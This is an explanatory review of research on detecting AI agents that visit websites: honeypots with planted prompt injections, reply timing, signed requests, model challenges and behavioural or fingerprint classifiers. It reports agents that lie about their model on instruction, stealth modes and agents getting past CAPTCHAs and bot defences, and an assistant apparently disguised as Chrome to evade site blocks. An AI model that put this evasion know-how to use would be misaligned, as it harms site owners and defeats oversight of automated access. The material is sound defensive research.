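Pasquini and colleagues tested this on five models, using a published wording of the same "important message" type that Reworr and Volkov had used. It asked the attacking agent to report which model it ran on. In 30 runs, no agent gave its own model's name, but the agents responded to the request 27 times, with empty messages, placeholders or a false name taken from the text. For Reworr and Volkov's purpose, a false answer is nearly as useful as a true one, since either shows that the visitor understood the request. The text test may therefore still work better than the lack of correct names suggests.

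However, planting text now carries a greater risk of exposing the decoy. The researchers examined the agents' messages and reasoning in 21 runs, excluding those in which the agent had seen the word "trap" in the name of the laboratory's own machine. In all 21, the agent identified the planted text as a prompt injection during the attack. In 12, it then called the server a honeypot or a trap because of the text. The agents kept attacking but told their operator, who in a real attack could then avoid the server and warn others.

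The same researchers got much better answers by making the model's name a required field in the connection procedure, as if it were an ordinary technical detail. Agents gave their true model in 14 of 15 runs. In a further experiment, the researchers told agents to lie about their model, and the agents gave the false name in 92% of runs. In 77% of those runs, the style of the text the agents wrote for the decoy still identified the right model.

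All the attackers in these experiments were AI agents, so the percentages measure how well the method tells one model from another, not how often it would mistake a script for an agent. A script's author can also put any model's name in the field.

### Timing something other than the reply

A server can also measure how long a visitor will wait. One decoy from Pasquini and colleagues accepts a request that looks routine and then sends nothing for 150 seconds. An agent's response depends mostly on its harness, the program that runs the language model's commands and returns the results. Some harnesses cancel a slow command at a fixed limit, while others leave it running and let the model do other work.

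The decoy also records whether several requests arrive at once and whether the harness has hidden parts of a planted password from the model. Together these signs identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. A harness's waiting limit is set in its code, so it stays the same when models become faster or slower, though the next version of the harness may change it. Ordinary scripts also have waiting limits, and the experiment didn't test any scripts, so this measurement is better for identifying which agent is attacking than for telling whether the attacker is an agent.

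Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggest that an agent that pauses at decision points within a session is more likely to have someone reviewing its output. This is plausible, but a reasoning model also takes longer over a hard choice than an easy one, and the server receives nothing during either pause.

daily.dev's *Catching AI Red Teamers in the Wild* summarises a case in which a decoy website recorded bursts of requests with pauses between them. It received 58 requests in 19 minutes, an average of one every 20 seconds, all through a single exit point of the anonymity network Tor. A person who launches small scripts and reads the results would produce bursts and pauses too. What the visitor did is more telling: it switched between several tools, changed strategy partway through, and picked out fake passwords from comments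 in the page's code.

All these measurements require the server to link requests that come from the same visitor. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, describe a campaign that sent almost every request through a different home or internet-provider address, using more than 220 addresses against a single target. A website that groups visitors by address would record hundreds of separate visitors making one request each, and would have no gaps to measure. An SSH login is less affected because its commands travel over one connection.

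### Counts since January 2025

The honeypot stayed online after the paper appeared. Its public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 attempts in December 2025. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that the total had passed 21 million by early 2026.

| Source of the count | Attempts | Followed the text | Also replied quickly | Detections per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
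| *Hunting for AI Hackers* | 7,584,034 | 8 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Reworr and Volkov, January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | No separate figure | 0.98 |
| Dashboard, December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 | 0.84 |
| Mittelsteadt and colleagues, early 2026 | Over 21 million | 14 | 3 | Under 0.67 |

Between the last two counts, more than four million attempts produced no new detections. The fourteen detections probably came from fewer than fourteen attackers, since they involved only seven network addresses, two of which account for four detections each. The three confirmed agents used different addresses, in Hong Kong, Poland and Singapore.

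Mittelsteadt and colleagues inferred from these numbers that autonomous hacking agents existed but were not yet a significant force. They added that the honeypot received only a narrow slice of the world's attacks, probably mostly opportunistic scanning of low-value targets.

That assessment is now out of date. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes a worldwide campaign, orchestrated with AI, against the print-management software PaperCut. GreyNoise's own decoy sensors recorded it from 31 August 2026. McCarthy and Ramati, of the cloud-security company Wiz, report a surge in agent-driven break-ins since late September. Many of the attackers used ARTEX, an openly available program in which a language model runs the attack, or one of its hundreds of modified copies. Software vendors disclosed twenty more related incidents in roughly the three weeks before the article appeared on 23 November.

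Palisade's honeypot could easily have missed such a change. The agents that Wiz investigated tried stolen cloud keys, sign-up pages, password resets and open storage, whereas the honeypot offers a weakly protected SSH login. Some attackers may also recognise decoys and leave. Pasquini and colleagues cite tests of a hacking agent called Rouxii, which identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the signs to look for, and in 19% without that list. As models slow down, fewer visiting agents will pass the speed test, so the number of confirmed agents could stay flat while the real number rises.

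Many of the agents Wiz found labelled their own work, with words such as "pentest" and running task numbers in their user-agent strings and account names. Wiz could therefore do much of its identification without planted text or reply times. These labels are easy to find but also easy to remove or fake, so a count based on them will over-represent careless operators.

Other recent figures measure different things:

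- Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, found 1,465 machines whose ARTEX control pages were exposed to the internet. The count came from scanning and includes machines whether or not they had attacked anyone. It leaves out operators who had secured their control page.
- *OllamaDrama* (2026) recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses in 84 days, on decoys that posed as servers hosting language models. It measured attacks on AI systems, which scripts and people can also carry out.
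- The 800% rise in Faisal's article likewise concerns attacks on AI software.

None of these figures gives the share of attackers that are AI agents, which Palisade tried to estimate with its ratio. Pasquini and colleagues have begun putting their own decoys on the internet. They have already recorded real agents, including a DeepSeek model in a harness they had never tested, but they describe their findings so far as sparse.

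Decoys are more reliable when they only have to raise an alarm. In *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, the security company Tracebit reports running ARTEX 59 times in a cloud environment containing decoy resources. Every run touched at least one decoy, usually within five minutes. With no misses in 59 runs, the true miss rate in that set-up is probably below about 5%, though Tracebit sells such decoys and designed the test. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect near-zero false positives from honeypots, because a decoy has no legitimate users. Their claim is only about whether a visitor is suspicious. A script that tries stolen passwords sets off the same alarm as an AI agent, which may be enough for a defender who only wants to shut the intruder out.

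## Signatures and challenges that ask a client what it is

A website that accepts AI agents can openly require a client to prove what it is before letting it in, rather than using a decoy to trick it into revealing itself. The client might prove who runs it, that a language model takes part in its actions, or that no person is steering it.

Signatures give some evidence of who runs a client, and challenges give some evidence that it uses a language model. No current method proves that nobody is directing the client, because a person can send anything an unattended agent can by running the same agent and approving or editing its messages. A fast reply may show that nobody had time to type it, but somebody could still have chosen the goal or corrected the agent a minute earlier. To rule that out, a website would need a complete record of what reached the agent, and it receives only what the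 agent sends.

### How a signed request works

Any client can put any name in its user-agent string. Web Bot Auth adds a digital signature that a website can check. The protocol is under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September draft, which relies on a pair of keys. The operator signs with the private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

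Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for developers, gives the steps for sites behind its network. For a company whose agent books flights on the travel site, they would be as follows:

1. The company generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It publishes the public key in a file called a key directory, at a fixed location on its own domain. The directory's reply also carries a signature from each key, so that nobody else can copy the directory and register it as their own.
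3. It registers the bot and the directory with Cloudflare through an online form.
4. The agent signs its requests. Each signature covers at least the travel site's domain and the address of the key directory, along with the times at which the signature was created and will expire.
5. Cloudflare finds the right public key, checks the signature, and passes the result to the travel site.

The protocol itself doesn't require the registration step. A site that has never dealt with the company can take the directory's address from the first request, fetch the keys and check the signature.

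A signature that covers only the domain is valid for every page on that site, and for any form contents, until it expires, so someone who copied it from a fare search could attach it to a booking. Encryption hides the signature from most outsiders, but a middleman that handles the decrypted request could copy it. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours, and Cloudflare's guide says that a minute is often enough. An agent can also sign the page's address and a digest of the contents, though the draft doesn't require this.

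A stolen key is harder to deal with because the protocol has no way to revoke it. The company can remove the key from its directory, but each site keeps accepting it until its stored copy of the directory expires, which takes a day in the draft's example.

An honest agent can also fail Cloudflare's check by following the latest draft exactly. That draft, from September, requires agents to write the directory's address in a new format, which Cloudflare's guide lists among the reasons a check will fail.

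### Why a script can sign too

None of these steps uses a language model. A few lines of code can produce the signature, so a script that submits the same form every night can sign as validly as an AI agent. According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at the given address signed the message. It doesn't establish "who operates the Agent", whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. The signature does let a site recognise a party it has dealt with before. However, an operator with a bad record can switch to a new address, and the protocol doesn't try to prevent this.

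Cloudflare built a programme called Signed Agents on this protocol in August 2025. Lee's *The age of agents* gives three conditions for membership: an end user generally directs the agent, the agent's platform signs its requests, and the agent complies with Cloudflare's policy. The first members were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Browserbase and Anchor Browser provide cloud browsers for other people's software, so their signatures identify the browser company, not the customer. The signature is equally valid whether the customer controls the browser with an AI agent or a fixed Playwright script. Cloudflare's own remote browser is in the same category, yet it also runs the company's URL Scanner, which does one set job for Cloudflare.

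Cloudflare no longer treats Signed Agents as a separate category. According to its *Verified bots*, since 1 July 2026 it has put them in its general "Verified" class and labelled each member by who can operate it. A "Direct" bot has a single operator, while an "Intermediary" is a service that many end users can operate. A website may trust an Intermediary without trusting everyone who uses it. Cloudflare is experimenting with a header that would pass on information about the end user, but Lee and Becker warn in *Your site, your rules* that such a system may not reach beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

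Most web requests carry no signature. Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing from this, since the sender could be a person, a script, or an agent whose operator never adopted the protocol. Some operators also have a reason not to adopt it, because an agent that identifies itself is the easiest kind to block. Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September 2026 Cloudflare would block agents by default on pages with advertisements, for domains new to its network. The agents that sign are therefore likely to be those whose operators expect sites to admit them, and a count of signatures would be poor evidence about the rest.

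### Tying an agent to a person

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking agents to the people who use them. "Identity binding" would tie an agent or its actions to the legal identity of a person or company, so that anyone the agent harmed could find someone to hold responsible. The paper also proposes IDs for individual running agents, which could carry further information, such as certificates about how an agent behaves.

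Such a link would help the travel site more than a browser company's signature does. If one person's agents booked forty seats for resale, the site could connect the bookings even if they came through several services. The link would still not show whether a language model chose the steps or the accountable person clicked every button. It would also let websites track people across the web, and a thief with someone else's credentials would pass as that person.

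Existing disclosure laws are much narrower. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive a person in the state about its artificial identity in order to influence a sale or a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person, so a partly automated account whose owner writes a fair share of the posts may not be covered.

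Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An account that posts canned sales messages by fixed rules could be a bot under California's definition, but it is probably not an AI system under the European one, which is not meant to cover software that only follows rules people wrote.

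Both laws protect people who might be misled in conversation. An agent that fills in a booking form is dealing with a server, so neither law clearly requires it to identify itself there.

### A challenge for language models

Xu and Li published Proof-of-Agentness in October 2026 to test whether a language model is participating in an interaction. They define a model as participating if the client uses its output to interpret information, select an action or produce a response. The challenge makes the client use tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and providers usually charge for, much as a CAPTCHA requires a person's attention.

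The website first prepares a private library. Xu and Li had a language model write theirs, which contains 40 report templates with blanks, 208 names to fill them, and 291 questions. Each question comes with a short function *f* that computes its answer. The site then runs each challenge in four steps:

1. It uses a secret random number to choose a template and fill the blanks with names and values. These facts form the "world state", *W*.
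2. It writes a report and a question from the template.
3. It computes the correct answer directly from the facts, as *f*(*W*), so it doesn't need a language model of its own.
4. It sends the client only the report and the question, and compares the client's reply with the correct answer.

In Xu and Li's worked example, the client receives a 624-word laboratory report and has to say which of two receptors, GABA-A or CXCR4, had the higher IC50 (the concentration at which a substance blocks half of a target's activity). The answer is CXCR4, with a value of 8.35 compared with 0.14 for GABA-A. The report mixes these figures with those for four other substances. It also contains an early remark that the receptors seemed interchangeable and, in a later paragraph, a retraction of that remark.

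Eight models each attempted the same 100 questions and answered 772 of the 800 correctly, or 96.5%. The best two got every question right and the worst got 85. A script that looked for text near the question's keywords scored 21%, and one that extracted facts with fixed patterns scored 4%. A challenge used 1,647 tokens on average, about 90% of them for reading the report and the question. The models' median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds, while the server needed about a third of a millisecond to create a challenge and check the answer. Two of the 28 failures happened because a Claude model's safety filter blocked questions about food safety.

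A script that passes 21% of the time is a problem if the site allows retries, because it would pass at least once in three independent attempts about 51% of the time. If the site instead required three correct answers in a row, the script's chance would fall to about 0.9%. A model with average accuracy would pass 90% of the time, but the weakest of the eight would pass only 61% of the time. Part of the script's success may come from the question format. Twenty of the 100 questions ask for a comparison between two named things, so a random choice on those would be right half the time. Xu and Li suggest screening out questions that simple programs can solve.

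The method also depends on keeping the template library secret. If the site picks among 40 templates with equal probability, a client would see all of them after an average of about 171 challenges. The client's author could then write an extraction rule for each template, so that the client could answer without a model. Xu and Li recommend replacing the library from time to time for this reason.

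### Scripts that borrow a model

Rewriting the library doesn't stop a script that forwards each challenge to a language model and submits the reply. This script satisfies Xu and Li's definition because a model produced a response in the interaction. The same script could then send a thousand booking requests by fixed rules, and the site would be wrong to conclude from the correct answer that a model was choosing them.

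Xu and Li treat this case as a question of cost. If one pass covers a thousand requests, the 1,647 tokens come to fewer than two per request. At an invented price of 20 cents per million tokens, 10,000 passes would cost about $3.30, which is too little to deter a ticket tout but perhaps enough to discourage someone sending worthless spam. The site can demand a new challenge every few requests, but this raises the cost for honest agents as well as scripts.

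A person can also pass by reading the laboratory report carefully and finding the two numbers. Xu and Li did not test the challenges on people. The median report is about 820 words, which takes most readers three or four minutes, so a one-minute limit would exclude nearly everyone working alone, but not someone who pasted the report into a chatbot.

Xu and Li also propose an "AgentScore" from 0 to 100 that combines several kinds of evidence. A client scores 100 if it passes a challenge or presents a verified declaration, such as a Web Bot Auth signature. They acknowledge that a script can use an authenticated agent identity. Because the signature proves possession of a key, not use of a language model, a signed script would also score 100. They describe this score as the website's decision to accept the evidence, but a site that wants to exclude scripts shouldn't accept a signature alone.

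### Classifying 720 visits

A website can also try to recognise agents passively, from their ordinary behaviour. Xu and Li tested this on a copy of a shopping website, where visitors had to put Wi-Fi adapters, a USB drive or wireless mice in a cart. Twelve people made 72 visits, six kinds of scripted bot made 432, and three kinds of AI agent made 216. One kind of bot imitated a person, and two used agents' tools to pass as agents.

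For each visit the researchers computed 40 measurements of the browser, the visitor's actions and their timing. They trained four kinds of statistical classifier on two of the shopping tasks and tested them on the third, rotating which task they tested on. They left out one bot that never ran the pages' code, which left 600 visits. On average the classifiers labelled 95.8% of visits correctly, and the best one made no mistakes. All the errors confused bots with agents.

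That last result rests on 24 visits by four people, because the other eight people's visits were used for training. If the 24 visits were independent, seeing no errors would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 12% for human visitors. But one person's visits tend to resemble each other. If we count four people instead of 24 visits, we can't rule out that the classifiers would fail on half of all people. All twelve people came from the researchers' own institute, and none was, for example, a customer who navigates by keyboard.

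The agents also varied little, as all three used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol or a model from the same family. The researchers tested the classifiers on the same three agents and five bots they had trained them on, changing only the shopping task. The 95.8% therefore measures how well a classifier recognises familiar software on a new task. An agent it has never encountered could be much harder to recognise.

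Mistaking bots for agents also matters more on a real site, where bots may outnumber agents by 220 to one, as they did in Packer's count. The weakest classifier labelled 47 of 360 bot visits as agents. At that rate, a site would wrongly flag almost 29 bots for every agent that visited. Even the classifier with a perfect score could have a true error rate of about 0.8%, or nearly two false alarms per agent.

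### Behavioural twins

Access to the visitor's own computer removes some of this uncertainty. An employer that manages its staff's laptops can examine the programs running on them as well as the traffic those programs send and receive. In November, Canale and Soulis (2026, *Detecting Shadow AI*) tested whether this access is enough to find AI agents that employees run without permission.

Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", which is the same program talking to a service that isn't AI. A detector that considers only the structure of processes and connections can't tell the two apart. A rule that looks for programs that keep a connection to a remote service open and run commands on the computer would match agents, but also package installers and administrators' scripts.

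They built 12 artificial agents and ran them alongside three AI components and nine harmless workloads, repeating the test five times on one Windows computer. Both rules that used only behaviour flagged every twin. Their own program, Agent Detector, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of the runs. It checks a program's connections against a list of 184 entries for language-model services and combines the result with evidence such as configuration files and installed tools.

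The test shows that the identity of the service provides information that behaviour does not, though one computer and 12 artificial agents are too few to estimate an error rate for real offices. Agent Detector can fail to identify the service. Many services share the same delivery network, so the program relies on Windows' temporary record of recent name look-ups, which keeps each entry for only one to five minutes. It also misses agents that reach their model through an unlisted relay.

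An agent that ran intermittently appeared in about one scan in three. Agent Detector scans every hour, so six scans would find such an agent about 91% of the time if each had an independent one-in-three chance. But every scan could miss an agent that runs briefly once an hour, if it always runs half an hour after a scan.

Knowing the service doesn't show who chooses the steps, either. Under its main rule, Agent Detector labels a program a probable agent if it talks to a model and also starts a command shell. The script that uses a model to generate comments on the morning's headlines would match this rule if it posted the result with a fixed shell command.

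### Is a page fetched for a user the user's visit?

A person who asks an AI assistant about a restaurant may never open the restaurant's website, because the assistant fetches the page and summarises it. In August 2025 Cloudflare and Perplexity, which runs such an assistant, disagreed publicly over how websites should treat these fetches.

Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe a Cloudflare test in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. The team bought new domains that no search engine had indexed. They used each site's robots.txt file, which states what automated clients may visit, to ask all such clients to stay away. They also blocked the two clients that Perplexity publicly declares. Perplexity still described the sites' contents in detail when asked about them. With the declared clients blocked, requests came from undeclared addresses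 and carried the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac. ChatGPT stopped when it met the same restrictions. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

Cloudflare put the disguised traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, in addition to 20 to 25 million declared ones. Perplexity's *Agents or Bots* (2025) replied that Cloudflare had mistaken other companies' traffic for Perplexity's. It attributed the 3 to 6 million requests to Browserbase and said Perplexity made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service, which would be at most 1.5% of Cloudflare's figure.

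Both companies could be partly right. Almost nobody else knew the new domains existed, so the fetches in the test very probably came from Perplexity or a service working for it. The daily total is weaker evidence, because Cloudflare obtained it by matching a fingerprint across its network, and a rented browser's fingerprint would also match requests made for its other customers. A signature might not have settled who was behind the requests, because Browserbase, which joined Signed Agents later the same month, signs as Browserbase.

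The companies also disagreed about what these requests are. Perplexity argues that a crawler visits millions of pages whether or not anyone has asked for them, while its assistant, like a web browser or an email client, fetches a page only when a user's question requires it and doesn't store the content or train on it. Cloudflare's test is consistent with this, since the researchers' own questions prompted the fetches. But fetching a page for a user can still go against the site owner's wishes, and a browser normally shows its user the page and its advertisements. Perplexity's argument also makes the disguise hard to defend, because an assistant that acts openly for a user has no need to pass as Chrome.

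Cloudflare has since moved closer to Perplexity's description of these visits. In July 2026, Lee and Becker introduced a classification that puts assistants that fetch pages during a chat under "Agent", meaning software that acts on a person's behalf, often while the person waits. Cloudflare's new default still blocks these assistants on pages with advertisements.

A website cannot confirm that a user prompted a particular fetch. A program that sent an assistant ten thousand prepared questions would cause the same requests as ten thousand people asking one question each.

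Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over an assistant in its Comet browser that shopped in customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. Perplexity had declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). In March 2026 a US district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. It held that Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation even if customers had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

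The appeals court reversed that decision in August. Ballard Spahr (2026) reports the court's reasoning that the federal anti-hacking law concerns access by a person, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". On that reasoning, the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

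The judges' reasoning depended partly on the fact that Comet passes information from the screen through the user's own device. The ruling may not extend to an assistant that fetches pages from its company's servers without the user's device or account. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity* notes that the judges limited their decision to the facts before them and set no general principle for AI agents.

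## Recognising AI agents by browser and mouse evidence

An agent leaves traces each time it connects to a website, requests a page and acts on it, even if it signs nothing and faces no challenge. In 2026 four research teams trained classifiers to recognise agents from these traces. All four reported near-perfect results on their own data, but it is less clear what the classifiers had learned to recognise.

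### From the handshake to the mouse

To set up encryption at the start of a visit, the client sends an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference, and some optional extensions. The list depends on the client's software, so a server can condense it into a short code and compare that with the codes of known programs. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, recorded 21 such codes across 12 automated tools and two ordinary browsers. ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, had a code of its own because it offered an unusual mix of 28 encryption methods and only 12 extensions. Agents running in Chrome on the researchers' laptops mostly had the same codes as the researchers browsing by hand.

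A handshake can also reveal more about the computer than about the agent. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, six agents fell into two groups by their preferred order of encryption methods. Chromium, the browser they run on, changes that order depending on whether the processor has circuits built for one of the methods. The researchers therefore think the grouping reflects the machines the agents ran on, and an agent could change groups by moving to another machine.

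An agent's request headers sometimes contradict each other. In the same study, 93% of requests from AutoGen, an open-source agent system, named one browser in the user-agent string and a different one in a second header. In 89% of its requests, Browser Use, also open-source, sent header combinations that no ordinary browser would produce. For example, a request for an image embedded in a page had a header indicating that no page had requested the image. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had almost identical handshakes and headers. A classifier that used only handshakes or only headers never identified Gemini correctly.

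A web page's code can read traits such as the screen size and the number of processor cores. Fayolle and colleagues and Wang and colleagues independently found that ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 cores. Few home computers have 13 cores. An agent running on the user's own computer usually reports that computer's traits. On one Mac, Wang and colleagues got the same browser fingerprint from three agents.

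The last kind of evidence is the visitor's behaviour. The 56 students in that study waited an average of 120 milliseconds between keystrokes and held each key for 97 milliseconds. The agents that typed key by key waited less than 10 milliseconds between keystrokes. The seven agents' pointers jumped to the target instead of moving continuously, and the press and release followed immediately. Some agents scrolled straight to an element, which suggests they had read the page's code, while others scrolled in short bursts, as if checking a screenshot after each one.

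The timings a page records can differ from those the agent's programmer intended. Browser Use's code waits 18 milliseconds between keys and holds each key for 1 millisecond, but the page recorded gaps of about 5 milliseconds and holds of about 10. The browser probably delayed the events while it redrew the page, then released them in batches.

Three of the teams measured how well each layer identifies the visitor's software. Wang and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1.

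| Evidence used | Fayolle and colleagues (accuracy) | Wang and colleagues (F1) | *Whose Agent Are You?* (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | 60% | – | – |
| Handshake | 45% | – | 77% |
| Request headers | Counted with browser traits | – | 82% |
| Timing of requests | – | – | 86% |
| Browser traits | 93% | 0.82 | – |
| Mouse, scroll and key events | – | 0.999 | 100% |
| Everything collected | 99% | 1.00 | 100% |

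The columns aren't directly comparable, because each team tested a different set of visitors. But the evidence a site can collect before the page's code runs was the weakest in both studies that measured it.

### Two labels or three

The two-label detectors that misclassified more than a third of agent sessions as human come from *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, a study by a team based mainly at the Technical University of Munich. The researchers trained four detectors on 5,000 human and bot sessions, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's model Claude did ten kinds of web task through Playwright.

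A simple neural network labelled 39.1% of the agent sessions (about 400) as human. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, mislabelled 34.5%, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, mislabelled 30.0%. XGBoost, another method built on decision trees, labelled every agent session as a bot.

The researchers then added an "agent" label and trained three detectors on equal numbers of human, bot and agent sessions. In 30 runs, no detector missed an agent session or labelled a human or bot session as an agent. They concluded that the two-label design had caused the earlier errors.

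However, their experiment changed both the labels and the training data. The two-label detectors were trained on no agents, and the three-label detectors on about 700. The researchers concede in a footnote that a two-label detector would recognise agents as bots if its training data labelled them that way, and XGBoost did so even without agents in its training data. The lack of examples could therefore explain the errors as well as the lack of a third label does. The main benefit of a third label is that it lets a site treat agents and scripts differently. The travel site could admit a customer's agent and refuse a script, which it can't do if its detector labels both as bots.

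### The rhythm that proved unnecessary

The Munich researchers had expected to recognise agents by their rhythm, a pause of more than a second while the model computed and then a burst of quick actions. They designed four timing features to capture this, including the variance of the gaps between actions and the time before the first action.

They started with 17 features of all kinds and removed them one at a time, on condition that the detector still found every agent. All four rhythm features were gone by the tenth removal. Two features survived to the end:

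- The **mouse event rate** is the number of pointer-movement events divided by the length of the session in seconds.
- The **click-duration spread** is the standard deviation of the time between pressing and releasing the mouse button.

Suppose an agent working through Playwright and a person each spend 40 seconds on the flight form and click four times. These figures are invented, but they are typical of the values in the study:

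| | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-movement events | 4 | 600 |
| Mouse event rate | 4 ÷ 40 = 0.1 per second | 600 ÷ 40 = 15 per second |
| Click durations (milliseconds) | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 85, 105, 110, 140 |
| Click-duration spread | About 0.1 milliseconds | About 20 milliseconds |

The detector learns cut-off values from its training data. If the cut-offs were, say, one mouse event per second and five milliseconds, this agent would be well below both and the person well above. The detector needed both features, because with the mouse event rate alone it found only 70% of the undisguised agent sessions.

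A separate search through 9,401 combinations of features selected a different pair, the mouse event rate and the share of clicks that follow a sudden pointer jump. The paper defines that share in two ways, one of which gives agents a value of zero while the other should give them a high value. The click-duration pair is therefore safer to rely on. The researchers also write that every combination included seven yes-or-no signs, such as whether the browser reports that it is automated, which would bring the total from two features to nine.

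Both surviving features come from the browser automation software rather than from how a language model works. When an agent tells Playwright to click a button, Playwright creates the click directly, without the mouse movement that comes before a person's click or the natural variation in how long a person holds the button down. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their detector as identifying automation pipelines rather than the agent's reasoning.

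The same is true of a fixed script. If the nightly booking script used the same Playwright click command, it should have the same near-zero values as the agent. The detector would then correctly recognise Playwright but not show whether a language model had chosen the click. Xu and Li's passive test, which did use working scripts, also suggests this, since all its errors confused bots with agents.

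The removal test shows only that a detector can do without an agent's timing when stronger evidence is available. Timing can still be informative. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, the timing of requests alone was enough to identify 86% of visits correctly, though it was least reliable for visits by people.

### What the 100% recall rests on

In the Munich study, the researchers simulated the scripted bots by drawing values for each feature from bell curves based on earlier literature, and never ran a script on a website. All the agent sessions came from one model using one automation tool. The human sessions came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs, who moved and clicked a mouse but never typed, scrolled or went to a second page.

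This last difference could have made detection trivial, because a classifier could learn to label anyone who types as an agent. The researchers therefore removed every feature related to typing or scrolling, and the detectors still found all the agents.

Their check doesn't cover differences in how the data were recorded. The CAPTCHA program sampled the pointer's position at fixed intervals, and the researchers reconstructed presses and releases from those samples. But they recorded the agents' sessions directly as browser events. A classifier could therefore be separating the two kinds of visitor by how their data were recorded rather than by how they behaved.

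The tests with disguised agents make this a serious concern. The researchers gave agents four levels of increasingly human-like behaviour, and the detectors caught all 1,274 disguised sessions. The agents imitated human pointer movement and, at the higher levels, human click durations. Both should have made the two features unreliable, yet together the features still identified every session. The researchers attribute this to events that automation fails to produce however the pointer moves. That may be right, but the recording method would also explain it, because an agent's session would be recorded in the agents' format even if its disguise were perfect.

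The researchers report no misses in 22,990 predictions, but these came from only 2,299 sessions, each judged ten times, and the training data included most of the undisguised sessions. A single test set held about 154 agents, and the researchers calculate that finding all of them is compatible with a true recall as low as 97.6%.

False alarms would be a bigger problem for a real site. The detector using the click-duration pair flagged none of the about 308 humans and bots in the test set as agents, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. If one visitor in 500 is an agent, as in Packer's count, a 1% rate would mean about five false alarms for every agent.

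### Nine defended sites

Fayolle and colleagues, at universities and research institutes in Lille and Rennes, tested agents alongside working scripts on ten decoy sites they had built. Seven sites had a single defence each, such as a CAPTCHA, a filter on user-agent strings, or a calculation the browser must complete before entering. Two combined several defences, and one had none. In early 2026 the researchers sent in six web agents, simple scrapers and Playwright-style scripts, and also visited the sites by hand. To succeed, an agent had to get in and publish a short post.

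OpenClaw, an open-source agent, passed all nine defences, as did Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, when running Sonnet 4.5. ChatGPT Agent failed only where the site used Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for the CAPTCHA. The Playwright-style scripts passed five of the seven single defences and neither of the combinations. Newer models have since replaced those that all these agents ran on, so current agents may do better.

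An agent's failure didn't always mean that the defence had worked. Claude for Chrome refused 20 times to solve one CAPTCHA, citing its safety rules, and the researchers counted these refusals as blocks. An agent whose model had looser rules might have got in. By contrast, Cloudflare's free bot blocker let even the simplest scrapers through, probably because their traffic came from university IP addresses with a good reputation.

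Although several agents got in everywhere, the researchers could still tell all of them apart afterwards. Their classifier identified the visitor's software, or recognised a human visit, with 99.3% accuracy from connection and browser traits alone, without mouse or keyboard data. Playwright-style scripts were recognisable mostly by a browser setting that marks the browser as automated.

This is better evidence than the simulated bots can provide, but the human data are limited to 40 visits by the researchers on two laptops, so each test set held only about eight human visits. The scripts also ran with default settings, and scripts set to hide the declaration might have been harder to separate from agents.

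Fayolle and colleagues also tested agents that offer a stealth mode, and conclude that such modes often make an agent easier to detect. A partial disguise changes only some traits, which produces combinations that genuine browsers rarely have. One product passed six of the seven single defences in its ordinary mode but only four in its stealth mode. Another passed five in its ordinary mode, and four and five in its two stealth modes, but the one that passed five also passed a combined defence that had stopped the ordinary mode.

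The researchers left their sites open to the public for about three more months, and no uninvited visitor clearly matched any of the six agents. Most visitors were crawlers and security scanners. The sites had random, unadvertised addresses, so nobody had a reason to send an agent there.

### Seven agents and one Cloudflare block

In the study by Wang and colleagues, the classifier FP-Agent identified all seven agents, while Cloudflare's service blocked only one, Manus, on the same tasks. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so it probably recognised Manus because the agent identifies itself.

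The comparison is less one-sided than "seven to one" makes it sound. The researchers trained FP-Agent on about 800 sessions from each of these seven agents and designed it to recognise only those agents and people. It did not have to tell an agent from a script, because the study included no scripts. Cloudflare's product was the free version, whose controls target crawlers and known AI services. It also has to avoid blocking the customers of a great many sites. Still, the comparison shows that a site owner who switched on the free protection in early 2026 would have let most of these agents through.

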